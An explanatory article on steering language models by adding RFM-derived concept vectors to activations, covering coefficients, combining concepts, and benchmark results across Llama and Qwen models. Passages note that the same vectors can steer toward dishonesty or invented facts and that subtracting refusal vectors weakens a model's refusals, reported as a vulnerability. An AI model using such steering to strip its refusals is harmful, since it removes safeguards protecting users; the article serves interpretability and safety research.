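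The one-minute figure doesn't apply to every model. Beaglehole and colleagues used A40 or A100 chips for models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, but two or three larger machines with about 100 gigabytes of memory each for Llama 3.3 70B. The figure presumably also excludes the search for a good coefficient. For each concept, Davarmanesh and colleagues generate answers to five questions at each of about six coefficients, and a judge model scores all 30 or so answers.

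Beaglehole and colleagues published their code on GitHub under the name neural_controllers, and Davarmanesh and colleagues published theirs as attention_guided_steering.

### Adding the vector back

To steer, a program intercepts each block's output and changes it before the next block receives it:

new activation = old activation + ε × concept vector

The control coefficient ε is the same everywhere, while the concept vector is the one for that block. A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take the activation (0.2, 0.5, −0.1), the concept vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and ε = 0.5:

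(0.2, 0.5, −0.1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.5, 0.9, −0.1)

Before steering, the projection onto the concept vector is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52. After steering, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02, an increase of 0.5. The third number stays the same because the concept vector's third number is zero.

A negative coefficient suppresses the concept. With ε = −0.5, the same activation becomes (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and its projection falls to 0.02. With ε = −1, the projection falls to −0.48, which is below zero and may bring out something like the concept's opposite. Suppression subtracts the same amount for every token, whereas erasing the concept would require a different amount for each one. A coefficient of −0.52 reduces this token's projection to zero, but it would lower another token's projection from 0.1 to −0.42.

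A model doesn't normally express a fear of marriage, so people rarely need to suppress one, but suppressing refusal is more practical. Davarmanesh and colleagues extract refusal vectors from the same general statements, with a prefix that tells the model to refuse because the question is "actually malicious".

During generation, the software adds each block's vector to that block's activations for every token in the user's prompt, and then for each new token in the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B with 31 steered blocks, this takes about 127,000 additions per token. The model already performs about 16 billion operations per token, so steering hardly slows it down.

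The question put to a steered model doesn't have to mention the concept. One test question for fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?" Davarmanesh and colleagues used their improved choice of tokens to extract vectors for fear of bacteria. Llama, steered with these vectors, answered "Tapeworms in contaminated water" and described an infected gut.

### Small pushes at many blocks

The push is applied at nearly every block, so its effect accumulates even with a coefficient of 0.5, which looks small for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each block adds its results to the activation it receives, so a push at one block carries into the next, where another is added. The total shift would be 15.5 if the concept vectors at all 31 steered blocks were identical, and about 2.8 if they were all perpendicular to one another. The true figure is probably between the two, not counting how the blocks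 respond to the altered activations.

Davarmanesh and colleagues' settings are consistent with such a build-up. When they steered only some of Llama 3.1 8B's blocks, they extended the search to coefficients as high as 4. For Llama 3.3 70B, they extended it to 6, although coefficients below 0.6 had been enough when they steered 79 blocks.

Most experiments steer every block or every block but the first. Davarmanesh and colleagues omit the first because including it tended to make the coefficient hard to tune. Beaglehole and colleagues steered every block for languages, poetry and Shakespearean English. For the two Newtons, they compared steering every block with leaving out the last five. For political leaning, they stopped earlier, at block 25 for some prompts and block 19 for others, counting from the first. They chose these ranges by hand, but later work derives them from the model's attention.

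### Choosing the coefficient

A coefficient that is too small leaves the answer unchanged, while one that is too large makes the text break off or stop making sense, which researchers call oversteering. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally choose a range for each model so that the smallest coefficient changes the answer and the largest causes oversteering. They then try several values in between.

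For translation, Beaglehole and colleagues asked the model for "another version" of an English sentence "with the same meaning", without naming a language. They generated answers at each candidate coefficient, had a judge model check that the result was in the target language, and had GPT-4o rate its accuracy from 1 to 4. For programs, they first counted words that suggested Python ("def" and "elif") or JavaScript ("function" and "const"). An attempt failed unless most of these words were JavaScript. The researchers kept the coefficient that worked best.

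The values that they and Davarmanesh and colleagues searched vary widely between models. For the Llama models in the second group, the table gives the ranges for labels of 1 and 0.

| Model | Blocks steered | Coefficients searched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | 0.2–0.7 for human languages, 0.4–0.8 for code | Beaglehole and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | all | 4–9 | Beaglehole and colleagues |
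| Llama 3.1 8B | 2–32 | 0.55–0.8 | Davarmanesh and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | 2–80 | 0.4–0.45 | Davarmanesh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B (Alibaba) | 2–48 | 6–9.5 | Davarmanesh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 2–64 | 15–21 | Davarmanesh and colleagues |

Davarmanesh and colleagues describe values between −1 and 1 as typical, but their Qwen experiments used values up to 21. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, but the lowest value in Gemma's range is five times the highest in Llama's.

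This is probably because activations have different lengths in different models, while a concept vector always has length 1. A push of 0.5 is large for an activation of length 2 but negligible for one of length 2,000. Blocks also rescale their inputs to a standard size before processing them, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the activation's length.

Activations can have lengths in the thousands. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) subtracted an average activation for ordinary nouns from the activation for a prompt about one concept in Gemma 3 27B, a later and larger Gemma model. At the block the study mainly used, the differences had an average length of 4,664. For a difference that long, at least one of the two activations must have a length of 2,332 or more.

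The same study shows that a coefficient can be interpreted only if the vector's length is known. It multiplies the differences at their full length, so its strength of 4, which looks like the low end of the range for Gemma 2 9B, produces a push about 18,700 units long at that single block. An RFM vector with the same coefficient produces a push 4 units long at each block.

Dividing the coefficient by a model's typical activation length would make coefficients easier to compare across models. They probably still wouldn't be interchangeable, because models also differ in how many blocks they have and in how strongly later blocks respond to the added vector.

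Davarmanesh and colleagues give each question the best score that any coefficient in the list achieved. The best coefficient can change from one question to the next, so a user who has to fix a single value in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

### Two concepts at once

To steer toward two concepts, Beaglehole and colleagues take a weighted sum of the two concept vectors at each block and multiply it by a common coefficient. For answers that are both poetic and dishonest, they used weights of 1.2 for poetry and 1.0 for dishonesty with a coefficient of 0.4, which scales the poetry vector by 0.48 and the dishonesty vector by 0.40. For Shakespearean English with harmful content, they used weights of 1.0 and 0.5 with a coefficient of 0.5, which scales the vectors by 0.50 and 0.25.

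If the two vectors are perpendicular, the combined push for poetry and dishonesty has a length of √(0.48² + 0.40²), or about 0.62, which is close to the 0.6 used for poetry alone. The length for the Shakespearean combination is about 0.56. So the combinations don't push the activations much harder than a single concept does, but the push toward each concept is smaller.

Real concept vectors are seldom perpendicular, so each push also affects the other concept. If ρ is the dot product of the two vectors, the projection onto the poetry vector changes by 0.48 + 0.40ρ and the projection onto the dishonesty vector by 0.40 + 0.48ρ:

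| Dot product ρ | Change along poetry | Change along dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

When combined vectors point in similar directions, they reinforce each other, so a coefficient that works for each one separately can oversteer the model. Vectors that point in opposing directions partly cancel, which weakens the concept with the smaller weight more.

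Concept vectors often overlap noticeably, at least when they come from simpler extraction methods. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured the dot products between 500 concept vectors scaled to length 1. The average was 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.28, about 20 times what random directions in that space would give. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared 1,036 concept vectors and found that those with related meanings align much more strongly than a typical pair. Even close neighbours remained distinguishable, since the gaps between them were more than twice the uncertainty in the vectors' directions. Anyone combining two moods, or two fears, should therefore compute the dot products first and adjust the weights.

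The size of the total push also limits how many concepts can be combined. With a total push of 0.6, four perpendicular concepts with equal weights would get 0.3 each, which is below the range from 0.4 to 0.8 that Beaglehole and colleagues searched for a single style.

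## Which concepts and models have been steered this way?

The main test of RFM steering is the benchmark of 512 concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues used in their 2026 *Science* study. They tried to steer all 512, and many of the attempts fail in at least one model, although MIT News reported that they could find and steer more than 500 concepts in some of the largest language models. When Davarmanesh and colleagues reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, reading activations at the same token as the original study, the average score was 49.3%.

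### Five classes of concepts

The benchmark has five classes of roughly 100 concepts each. The table's examples come from MIT News and its scores from the rerun by Davarmanesh and colleagues. A topophile is a person who loves a particular place.

| Class | Whom a steered answer should sound like | Examples | Score in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | someone in a particular mood | boastful, detachedly amused | 99.0% |
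| Personas | a particular person | Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson | 62.5% |
| Experts | a specialist | medievalist, social influencer | 54.7% |
| Topophiles | someone who loves a particular place | Boston, Kuala Lumpur | 20.0% |
| Fears | someone with a particular fear | marriage, insects, buttons | 10.3% |

The average of 49.3% counts each class equally, so moods contribute two-fifths of it. The other four classes average 36.9%. Attempts to steer toward a fear or a place with these settings are likely to fail most of the time.

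With about 100 concepts in a class, luck in choosing them would typically shift the class's score by no more than five points, so the large gaps in the table are too big to explain that way. Llama scores much higher on moods than on fears, but most fears become steerable in the same model when one extraction setting changes. A low score therefore shows only that a particular procedure failed, not that the model lacks directions for those concepts.

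All five classes describe the imagined speaker's identity, mood, attachments or fears, and an answer can pass just by sounding like that speaker. A model steered toward "medievalist" may write like a historian of the Middle Ages without being any more accurate about the history, so the benchmark tests tone and point of view much better than knowledge or skill.

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that models contain concepts they don't openly express, and that his group's method can activate them in ways that prompting can't. The benchmark alone can't establish this advantage over prompting, because its vectors come from prefixed prompts and so capture only what an instruction already brings out in the activations. A steered answer also doesn't reveal a model's own leanings. If a model writes like a conspiracy theorist under steering, it is capable of that voice, but this isn't evidence that it favours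 conspiracy theories without steering.

### How an answer earns its score

Each class has its own five questions. In the rerun by Davarmanesh and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each answer 1 if it expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. With 512 concepts, five questions and about six control coefficients, one model produces roughly 15,000 answers, too many for a small research group to read.

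A question counts as a success if any coefficient scores 1, and a concept's score is the share of its five questions that succeed. The percentages in the table are averages of these scores, so they don't show how many concepts can be steered dependably. A class of 100 concepts would score 60% if 60 of them succeeded on every question and the other 40 on none. It would also score 60% if all 100 succeeded on three questions out of five, although no concept would then be dependable.

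This score can be much higher than any single fixed coefficient achieves. Suppose that, for one concept, steering succeeds on the first question only at a coefficient of 0.55, on the second only at 0.65, on the third at 0.65 and 0.7, on the fourth only at 0.8, and on the fifth at none. The concept scores 80%, but the best single coefficient, 0.65, succeeds on only two of the five questions, or 40%.

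Allowing six attempts per question also gives GPT-4o six chances to wrongly accept an answer. If it did so for 5% of answers, and its errors were independent, about 26% of questions would pass by accident. For fears, only 10.3% of questions passed, so the rate of independent false acceptances there must be below 2%. The mood results can't rule out a higher rate, because 99% of questions passed. An ordinary answer might already seem mildly cheerful, so crediting all of those passes to steering would require GPT-4o's scores for unsteered answers to the same questions.

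For programs, Beaglehole and colleagues did check GPT-4o's ratings against an objective test. They steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, had GPT-4o rate the results from 1 to 5, and tested 15 programs picked at random from those with the top rating. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did so once the researchers deleted an extra curly bracket. GPT-4o's top rating is therefore a good sign that a program works, but this is little evidence that GPT-4o can judge whether a response sounds like a topophile.

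### Newer and larger models

Beaglehole and colleagues ran the benchmark on three Llama models and found that newer and larger ones were more steerable. They repeat this finding in the *Science* article, in a passage quoted by UC San Diego. Three models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, especially one attributed to both newness and size. The researchers still expect the method to work on any open model, including those small enough to run on a laptop.

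Later scores don't support the claim that newer models are more steerable. When Davarmanesh and colleagues used labels of 1 and 0, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 8 points below the older Llama 3.1 70B with 400 prompts and 11 points below it with 1,200. Meta released the two models about five months apart in 2024, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how steerability changes over the years.

A larger model might score higher for several reasons. It may follow the prefix more reliably, which would make the two halves of the training data easier to tell apart. It has more blocks, and steering adds a concept vector at each one. It also writes better, and GPT-4o may recognise a well-written Ada Lovelace more easily than a clumsy one. In that case, the score would rise with size even if the concept vectors were no better.

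An informal experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests the opposite. The author used contrasting prompts about owls and hawks to find a vector, then steered models toward "owl" while asking what type of bird a caracara is (it belongs to the falcon family). At increasing steering strengths, the author counted the answers containing "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model could no longer solve. Small models had a range of strengths at which they gave the wrong bird but could still program. Large models had no such range because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

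This result comes from one question and a different extraction method, so it doesn't refute the result on the 512 concepts. The tasks also differ. An answer can sound boastful without contradicting any fact, whereas the caracara question has a right answer that a larger model has probably learned more firmly. Both findings could hold if larger models are easier to steer into a role but harder to steer into a factual error. A fair test would apply RFM vectors for both kinds of concept to the same series of models.

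### Names, styles and invented facts

The February 2025 preprint covers a wider range of concepts than the benchmark but includes far fewer measurements. Most of its results are sample answers selected by the researchers, which show that a steering effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

Steering can change what a name refers to. Llama 3.1 8B normally describes the physicist when asked what Newton is known for. With the Cam Newton vectors added, it describes the quarterback of the Carolina Panthers, the first pick in the 2011 draft, who lost Super Bowl 50 to the Denver Broncos. The steered model also answers that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta when asked whether Newton was born in America. The steering is fairly specific, since the answers shift to one athlete rather than to sport in general.

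When Beaglehole and colleagues steered in the opposite direction and asked about Cam Newton, the model wrongly gave his birth year as 1646, although without steering it correctly gives Isaac Newton's as 1643. They tried six coefficients, from 0.3 to 0.8, and two choices of blocks, so the sample answers come from a search over 12 settings.

Styles carry over to unrelated subjects. When steered with the Shakespearean English vector, Llama gives informative answers to modern questions in old-fashioned language. With the poetry vector, it writes in short stanzas with an occasional rhyme, such as "pain" with "strain". The researchers also steered toward political positions and scientific subjects.

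The vectors for hallucination make the model invent things. When asked whether forest fires cause earthquakes, it gave a pseudo-mathematical estimate of the percentage of fires that do. Reducing hallucination or deception would be more useful, and the obvious way to try is to subtract the same vectors. But the training prompts told the model to make up something that seemed correct, so the vectors may represent deliberate invention. Subtracting them could make a model less likely to make things up on request without stopping it from confidently stating facts it recalls incorrectly.

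The same reversal can weaken a model's refusals, as UC San Diego and MIT News both report. The researchers present this as a vulnerability of the models.

### From English to other languages

In one of two experiments involving languages, the concept was the language itself. Beaglehole and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B sentences in a source language such as English and steered the models toward Mandarin Chinese, German or Spanish. Both models translated the sentences successfully.

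In the other experiment, the researchers found that a vector for some unrelated concept, extracted from English prompts, still works when the conversation is in another language. UC San Diego names Chinese and Hindi among the languages. This result is more informative about how models store concepts, because later blocks must turn the same vector into English words in one conversation and Chinese words in another. If the vector for a fear only made certain English words more likely, adding it during a Chinese answer should produce stray English words or nothing useful.

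It also rules out some shortcuts that a probe might learn. A direction that depended on the exact wording of the English prefix would be unlikely to work on a Hindi question. But a direction for "playing a role" could also transfer, so the experiment doesn't remove every ambiguity in the training prompts. In practice, users can write one set of prompts in English instead of translating 400 statements into every language they want to steer in.

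### Several concepts at once

Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an advance that they can combine concepts when steering, such as dishonesty and verse, because two earlier studies had reported failures when adding a combination of vectors at the same layer. One of those studies did impose several formatting instructions at once, such as length and the use of particular words, and the other shifted answers to two-option questions. According to Beaglehole and colleagues, neither steered the content of open-ended text.

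It isn't clear that the combinations work because of the RFM. The new experiments also spread small pushes over all the blocks, which could be the reason instead. Extracting vectors with difference in means and adding them in the same way, at the same blocks, would separate the two explanations.

The sample answers also don't show how often combinations succeed. The 512 concepts can form 130,816 pairs, and some pairs are surely harder than others. An answer can easily be both poetic and dishonest, because poetry concerns its form and dishonesty its content. Boastfulness and detached amusement are harder to combine because both determine the tone. A systematic test could score each concept separately in the combined answers. If two concepts each succeed 70% of the time alone and don't interfere, both should appear in about 49% of combined answers, and a much lower figure would suggest interference.

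### Steering a rating up and down

For moods, a judge gives an answer a 1 if the mood is recognisable and a 0 if it is not. The experiment with vectors from Amazon star ratings instead measures the effect of steering on a scale. Beaglehole and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the list of 100 items for Llama and Gemma to review.

The researchers rescaled each model's coefficients to run from −1 to 1 so that the two models could be compared despite their very different ranges. They concluded that sentiment lies roughly on a continuum in activation space because the average rating rose gradually with the coefficient.

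An average rating can rise smoothly even if no single item's rating does. An average of three stars could come from 100 three-star reviews, or from 50 one-star and 50 five-star reviews. In the second case, each item would flip from bad to good at its own threshold. The researchers report that they could also produce moderately positive and moderately negative reviews, which suggests that individual ratings change gradually, but the spread of ratings at each coefficient would be better evidence than the average.

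The experiment also doesn't show that graded labels are necessary. Earlier researchers had steered sentiment with vectors from positive and negative prompts, and a coefficient can take any value no matter how the vector was found. Extracting a second vector from only the one-star and five-star reviews and comparing the two curves could show what the middle ratings contribute.

The vectors generalised beyond their training data. Although every training review was of an appliance, the same steering produced a negative review of a Harry Potter film and a positive review of a student's poor homework, each specific to its subject. In the homework example, the steering overrode the prompt's description of the work's quality, so a steered model's rating reflects the chosen coefficient more than the item being reviewed.

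### Images, written reasoning and music

The conspiracy-theorist demonstration used a Llama vision model with 90 billion parameters. UC San Diego describes what may be the same example, in which the model answered a question about the Blue Marble photograph, taken by the crew of Apollo 17, with a story that NASA was hiding a flat Earth. The method needs no change for a vision model like this one, because the model still produces text through a stack of blocks. One answer can't show whether steering works as often on questions about pictures as on questions about text.

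The *Science* study also included models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company best known for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Steering affects those steps as well as the final answer, so a concept has more opportunity to influence the conclusion. Steering too strongly can also disrupt the text over hundreds or thousands of extra tokens. MIT News mentions "brevity" and "reasoning" as traits the method could strengthen, and both would be useful in such models if the answers stayed correct.

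*Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* takes the method furthest from text by applying it to MusicGen, which generates music one short segment at a time, much as a language model generates tokens. The steered concepts are musical attributes, such as particular notes and chords. These make good test concepts because anyone can check the recording for them, whereas whether an answer sounds like Ada Lovelace depends on a judge's opinion.

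## Why does a concept seem impossible to steer until one setting is changed?

In the rerun of the 512-concept benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's score on fears rose from 10.3% to 74.5% when Davarmanesh and colleagues read the activations two tokens earlier in each prompt and kept the model, the prompts and the RFM the same. The lower score alone makes it look as if the model has no usable directions for most fears.

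### Four tokens that every prompt shares

In each of the first four rows of the table, the activations at every block come from the same token, one of the four that end every Llama prompt. In the last row, a rule picks one of the four separately for each block.

| Token used | Moods | Personas | Experts | Topophiles | Fears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 72.5% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 61.3% |
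| "assistant" | 78.8% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 99.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 96.9% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 39.9% |
| Chosen per block | 99.0% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 72.7% | 78.2% |

Of the four tokens, the opening marker works best by far for fears and topophiles, while the closing marker, which Beaglehole and colleagues had used, works best for the other three classes. Moods are the easiest class and fears the hardest at the closing marker, but fears score slightly higher than moods at the opening marker.

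Some of the failures are near misses. When Llama was steered toward a fear of bacteria with vectors from the closing marker, it expressed fear, but not of bacteria. It answered that the scariest thing in the world was a never-ending nightmare, and added a shudder and a whimper. With vectors from the line break, a model steered toward "behavioral economist" introduced itself as a cognitive psychologist. The researchers selected these samples, so the samples don't show how common near misses are. They do suggest that the closing marker works so well for moods because a mood needs only the right tone, while a fear also needs the right object, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

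Davarmanesh and colleagues found a similar dependence on the token with PCA, difference in means and both kinds of regression, so it isn't specific to the RFM.

### Letting attention choose the token

With four tokens and 32 blocks, there are 4³² ways to assign a token to each block, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Nobody can test them all, so Davarmanesh and colleagues use a shortcut based on attention. At each block, the attention weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens add up to 1. The researchers assume that a token which puts a lot of weight on the prefix has probably absorbed the concept. For token t in prompt p, the total weight on the k tokens of the prefix is

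S(t, p) = a(t, 1) + … + a(t, k)

where a(t, j) is the weight that t gives to the prefix's token number j. At each block, the rule picks the token s that has the largest total in any of the 200 prefixed prompts:

s = argmaxₜ maxₚ S(t, p)

Suppose there are only two prefixed prompts. The opening marker puts 0.30 of its attention on the prefix in one prompt and 0.10 in the other, while the closing marker puts 0.22 and 0.20. The rule picks the opening marker because 0.30 is the largest of the four totals. A rule based on averages would pick the closing marker, which averages 0.21 to the opening marker's 0.20.

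The attention rule raised the average score from 49.3% to 78.2%, and it selects tokens without using any steered answers. It most often selected the opening marker for fears and the closing marker or the line break for moods, which broadly matches the scores for fixed tokens.

Most of the gain comes from matching the token to the class. Using the best fixed token for each class would average 73.5%, although finding those tokens takes a full round of steering and scoring. The remaining 4.7 points come almost entirely from the experts class, which reaches 78.6% even though no fixed token gets it above 54.7%. The best token for that class apparently differs between concepts or between blocks.

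The results also depend on the rule itself. Averaging over prompts instead of taking the maximum lowered the overall score to 73.1%. The score for topophiles fell from 77.9% to 52.7%, while the score for personas rose from 62.7% to 68.3%. The maximum's better overall score is odd, since one unusual prompt out of 200 can decide the choice.

Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose activations differ most between prefixed and plain prompts. This improved steering less, and they suspect the differences partly reflect things unrelated to the concept, such as the token's position in the prompt. All of these comparisons use the same 512 concepts, so if the researchers chose the winning rule by its scores, 78.2% slightly overestimates how well it would do on new concepts.

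### Labels that measure attention

Their second change concerns the labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of a prefix that tells the model to play someone afraid of snakes. It should matter a great deal when the next question is "What is your greatest fear?" and hardly at all when the question is "What color is the sky?" With ordinary labels, the RFM has to fit the value 1 to both activations. A soft label replaces the 1 with the attention total for the chosen token:

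y(p) = S(s, p) if p has the prefix, and y(p) = 0 if it doesn't

In the example with two prompts, the labels become 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 1. The labels also vary from block to block because the attention weights do.

Soft labels may make token position less useful as a shortcut. The prefix shifts the chosen token by the same number of positions in every prefixed prompt, so position can separate prefixed prompts from unprefixed ones but can't explain why one prefixed prompt has a label of 0.30 and another 0.10. Soft labels don't remove the ambiguity about role-playing, though, because attention to "Personify someone" counts toward the label just as much as attention to "afraid of marriage".

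In Llama 3.1 8B, soft labels raised the average from 78.2% to 94.8%. Fears rose from 72.7% to 91.5% and personas from 62.7% to 93.6%, while moods fell from 99.0% to 96.9%.

In this comparison, the researchers tried ten coefficients from 0.55 to 1 with soft labels but only six from 0.55 to 0.8 with labels of 1 and 0, which gave soft labels more chances to pass. When they repeated the test using the extended range for both, the average was about 78% with labels of 1 and 0 and 95% with soft labels, so the extra attempts don't explain the gain.

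That check also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. With labels of 1 and 0, the score for topophiles fell from 78% to 73% when the range was longer. The score counts only the best attempt, so extra attempts can't lower it. If the longer range includes every value in the shorter one, as it appears to, the drop must come from chance in the generated answers or in GPT-4o's verdicts. A difference of about five points in a single class's score therefore means little.

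Soft labels didn't help every model. The table gives the average over the five classes, and the researchers tripled the number of prompts only for the two larger models.

| Model | Labels 1 and 0, 400 prompts | Soft labels, 400 prompts | Labels 1 and 0, 1,200 prompts | Soft labels, 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
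| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 72.1% | 85.9% |

Soft labels lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by more than ten points with 400 prompts, and all five classes got worse. With 1,200 prompts, soft labels scored slightly higher than labels of 1 and 0. Davarmanesh and colleagues think the benefit of extra data supports their view that labels of 1 and 0 miss differences between prompts, but that view doesn't explain why soft labels lowered the score with 400 prompts. Soft labels may be noisier, since attention is an imperfect measure of how active a concept is, and a larger sample would help average out the noise.

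In the experiment on dataset size, the researchers also scaled every activation to the same length and rescaled the soft labels to a common range, so these results depend on those settings too.

### Deciding which blocks to steer

The third remedy replaces the usual hand-picked range of blocks with a statistical test. Attention has several parts called heads, each with its own weights. For each head and each prefixed prompt, Davarmanesh and colleagues add up the attention that the chosen token gives to the prefix. They then shuffle the token's attention weights among the positions in the prompt 500 times and count how often the prefix receives at least as much attention as it did before. They treat the attention to the prefix as significant if this happens in no more than about 1% of the shuffles.

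The shuffling leaves out the chosen token's attention weights on itself and on the prompt's first token, which tends to attract attention whatever it is.

To see how the test works, suppose there are ten tokens, the prefix occupies three of them, and all the weights differ. There are 120 ways to choose which three weights go to the prefix. If the prefix has the three largest weights, only that arrangement does as well (0.8%), and the result is significant. If it has the largest, second largest and fourth largest, two arrangements match or beat it (1.7%), and the result isn't significant.

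A block's concept enrichment score is the average number of significant results across its heads and the prefixed prompts. To test the score, the researchers steered only the k blocks with the highest scores, then only the k with the lowest, for every possible k. Steering the high-scoring blocks succeeded much more often in both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

This test used only 25 concepts, five from each class. Each concept accounts for four percentage points, so the test can distinguish good blocks from bad ones but can't precisely determine the best number of blocks to steer. Steering all the blocks worked best for the 8B model. For the 70B model, steering about 70 of the 80 blocks worked best, but steering roughly half of them did about as well.

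The 94.8% came from steering blocks 2 to 32, as before, so block selection contributed nothing to it. Choosing the token added 28.9 points to the original 49.3%, and soft labels added another 16.6.

The enrichment scores also show roughly where the prefix has most influence. In the 8B model, they are generally highest from block 5 to block 20 and close to zero in the first few and last few blocks. In Llama 3.3 70B, the high scores are in a small group of blocks toward the front, but topophiles and personas have one peak between blocks 10 and 40 and another between 65 and 75. In Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, the high scores are toward the back. A rule such as "steer the middle blocks" may therefore work in small models but fail in larger ones.

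*Steering at the Source* (2026) also found an uneven distribution, on a finer scale. It traced a persona's style to a small group of heads in one attention layer, which it calls Style Modulation Heads.

Steering every block worked best in the 8B model, even though some of its blocks have scores near zero. A block's score measures how much the chosen token attends to the prefix in that block, but each block also passes on what it received from the blocks below. The last blocks can carry a concept in their activations without attending to the prefix again, so an RFM may still find a good vector there.

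### What a failed attempt shows

Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.3% on fears in one run and 91.5% in another with the same parameters, so the lower score came from the extraction settings, not from a lack of directions in the model. Failure to steer the remaining concepts, or a trait in an audit, therefore doesn't show that the model lacks them.

The choice of token can also reverse comparisons between concepts. Experts are far easier to steer than topophiles when the token is fixed at the closing marker (54.7% to 20.0%), but topophiles are easier at the opening marker (76.7% to 36.3%).

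Extraction settings may also affect comparisons between models. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer, larger models are more steerable. That result might partly reflect settings that happen to suit those models. The question is open because Davarmanesh and colleagues break down their scores by token only for the 8B model. Answering it would require the same breakdown for models of several sizes.

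With soft labels, the 8B model reaches 94.8%, while neither 70B model exceeds 85.9% under any of the four conditions in the table. The comparison isn't clean, since each model had its own coefficients and the data was treated differently. Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that large models are always easier to steer.

Whether the older or newer 70B model is easier to steer also depends on the settings. The older model scores higher with labels of 1 and 0, but the newer one leads by more than ten points with soft labels and 400 prompts.

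*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, and it limits this finding to "this method". That limit is right, because a different token or a different set of blocks might have worked.

### What the judge's score leaves out

All these percentages depend on GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers to a question about the concept. Because Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the best coefficient for each question, they in effect tuned it on the same questions they scored. They didn't test how well one coefficient, fixed in advance, would work on new questions.

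In the soft-label runs, GPT-4o had ten chances per question to wrongly accept an answer, instead of six, but independent errors of this kind can't explain a score of 95%. When the vectors came from "assistant", with six attempts per question, topophiles passed only 6.7% of their questions. Even if all of those passes were mistakes, the same error rate over ten attempts would produce a score of only about 11%.

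The researchers describe the result as steering about 95% of the concepts, but 94.8% is the average share of questions passed. Each concept had five questions, so an average that high means at least about 74% of the concepts passed all five and at most about 5% failed them all. The result is still strong, but the share of concepts that can be steered dependably could be well below 95%.

A pass is also a poor measure of the answer's quality. The questions include an instruction to answer in 20 words or less, which gives a steered model little room to drift off the subject or become incoherent. Some answers exceed the limit anyway, and the scoring has no penalty for that. Qwen2.5 32B, steered toward Albuquerque with soft labels, described a shrine to the city in 37 words.

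The sample answers show other weaknesses that a yes-or-no score can hide. Steered toward "theoretical computer scientist", Llama 3.3 70B produced a question about "the NP-completeness of the halting problem", which sounds expert but makes no sense, because some algorithm, however slow, can solve every NP-complete problem, and no algorithm solves the halting problem. Qwen2.5 14B, steered toward Bogotá and then toward Cairo, both times gave its favourite place as Hangzhou, where Qwen's maker, Alibaba, has its headquarters. The vectors had apparently captured the love of a place but not which place. Both Qwen answers came from steering with soft labels, so soft labels don't always prevent the near misses.

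Other answers name the concept instead of expressing it. Steered toward "blunt" with soft labels and asked for a song title that described its mood, Qwen2.5 32B answered "Feeling Bleh: Super Blunt & Nowhere to Hide". With labels of 1 and 0, it gave a short, obscene dismissal, which is surely blunter. Llama 3.3 70B, steered toward "defensive", also used the concept's name, although its tone was defensive too. If GPT-4o gives credit for the word alone, the score overstates how well steering changes the writing. Deleting the concept's name from the answers before scoring them would be a simple test of this.

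Other evaluations collect more information. *Mind the Coherence Gap* had GPT-4o mini rate steered answers separately for coherence and behaviour, each from 1 to 5. On the behaviour scale, a 3 means no change from the unsteered model, so an answer gets no credit for something the model would have done anyway. The separate coherence rating would show when a coefficient produces the right concept in broken sentences. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, uses a judge to score long answers, so a vector has to keep working far past the first 20 words.

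## Do these directions steer better than those from simpler methods, or than a prompt?

Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted vectors for all 512 benchmark concepts with five methods, giving each the same prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and the same 1 and 0 labels. With their best rule for choosing tokens, the RFM scored highest, at 78.2%. Difference in means, the simplest of the five, reached 74.4%.

The table shows each method's average over the five classes of concepts, for each choice of token.

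| Method | "assistant" | Line break | Closing marker | Opening marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 26.6% | 39.9% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Difference in means | 24.3% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 49.4% | 74.4% |
| PCA | 24.2% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 49.1% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 26.8% | 41.5% | 44.6% | 55.1% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 27.3% | 34.6% | 40.2% | 34.2% | 50.8% |

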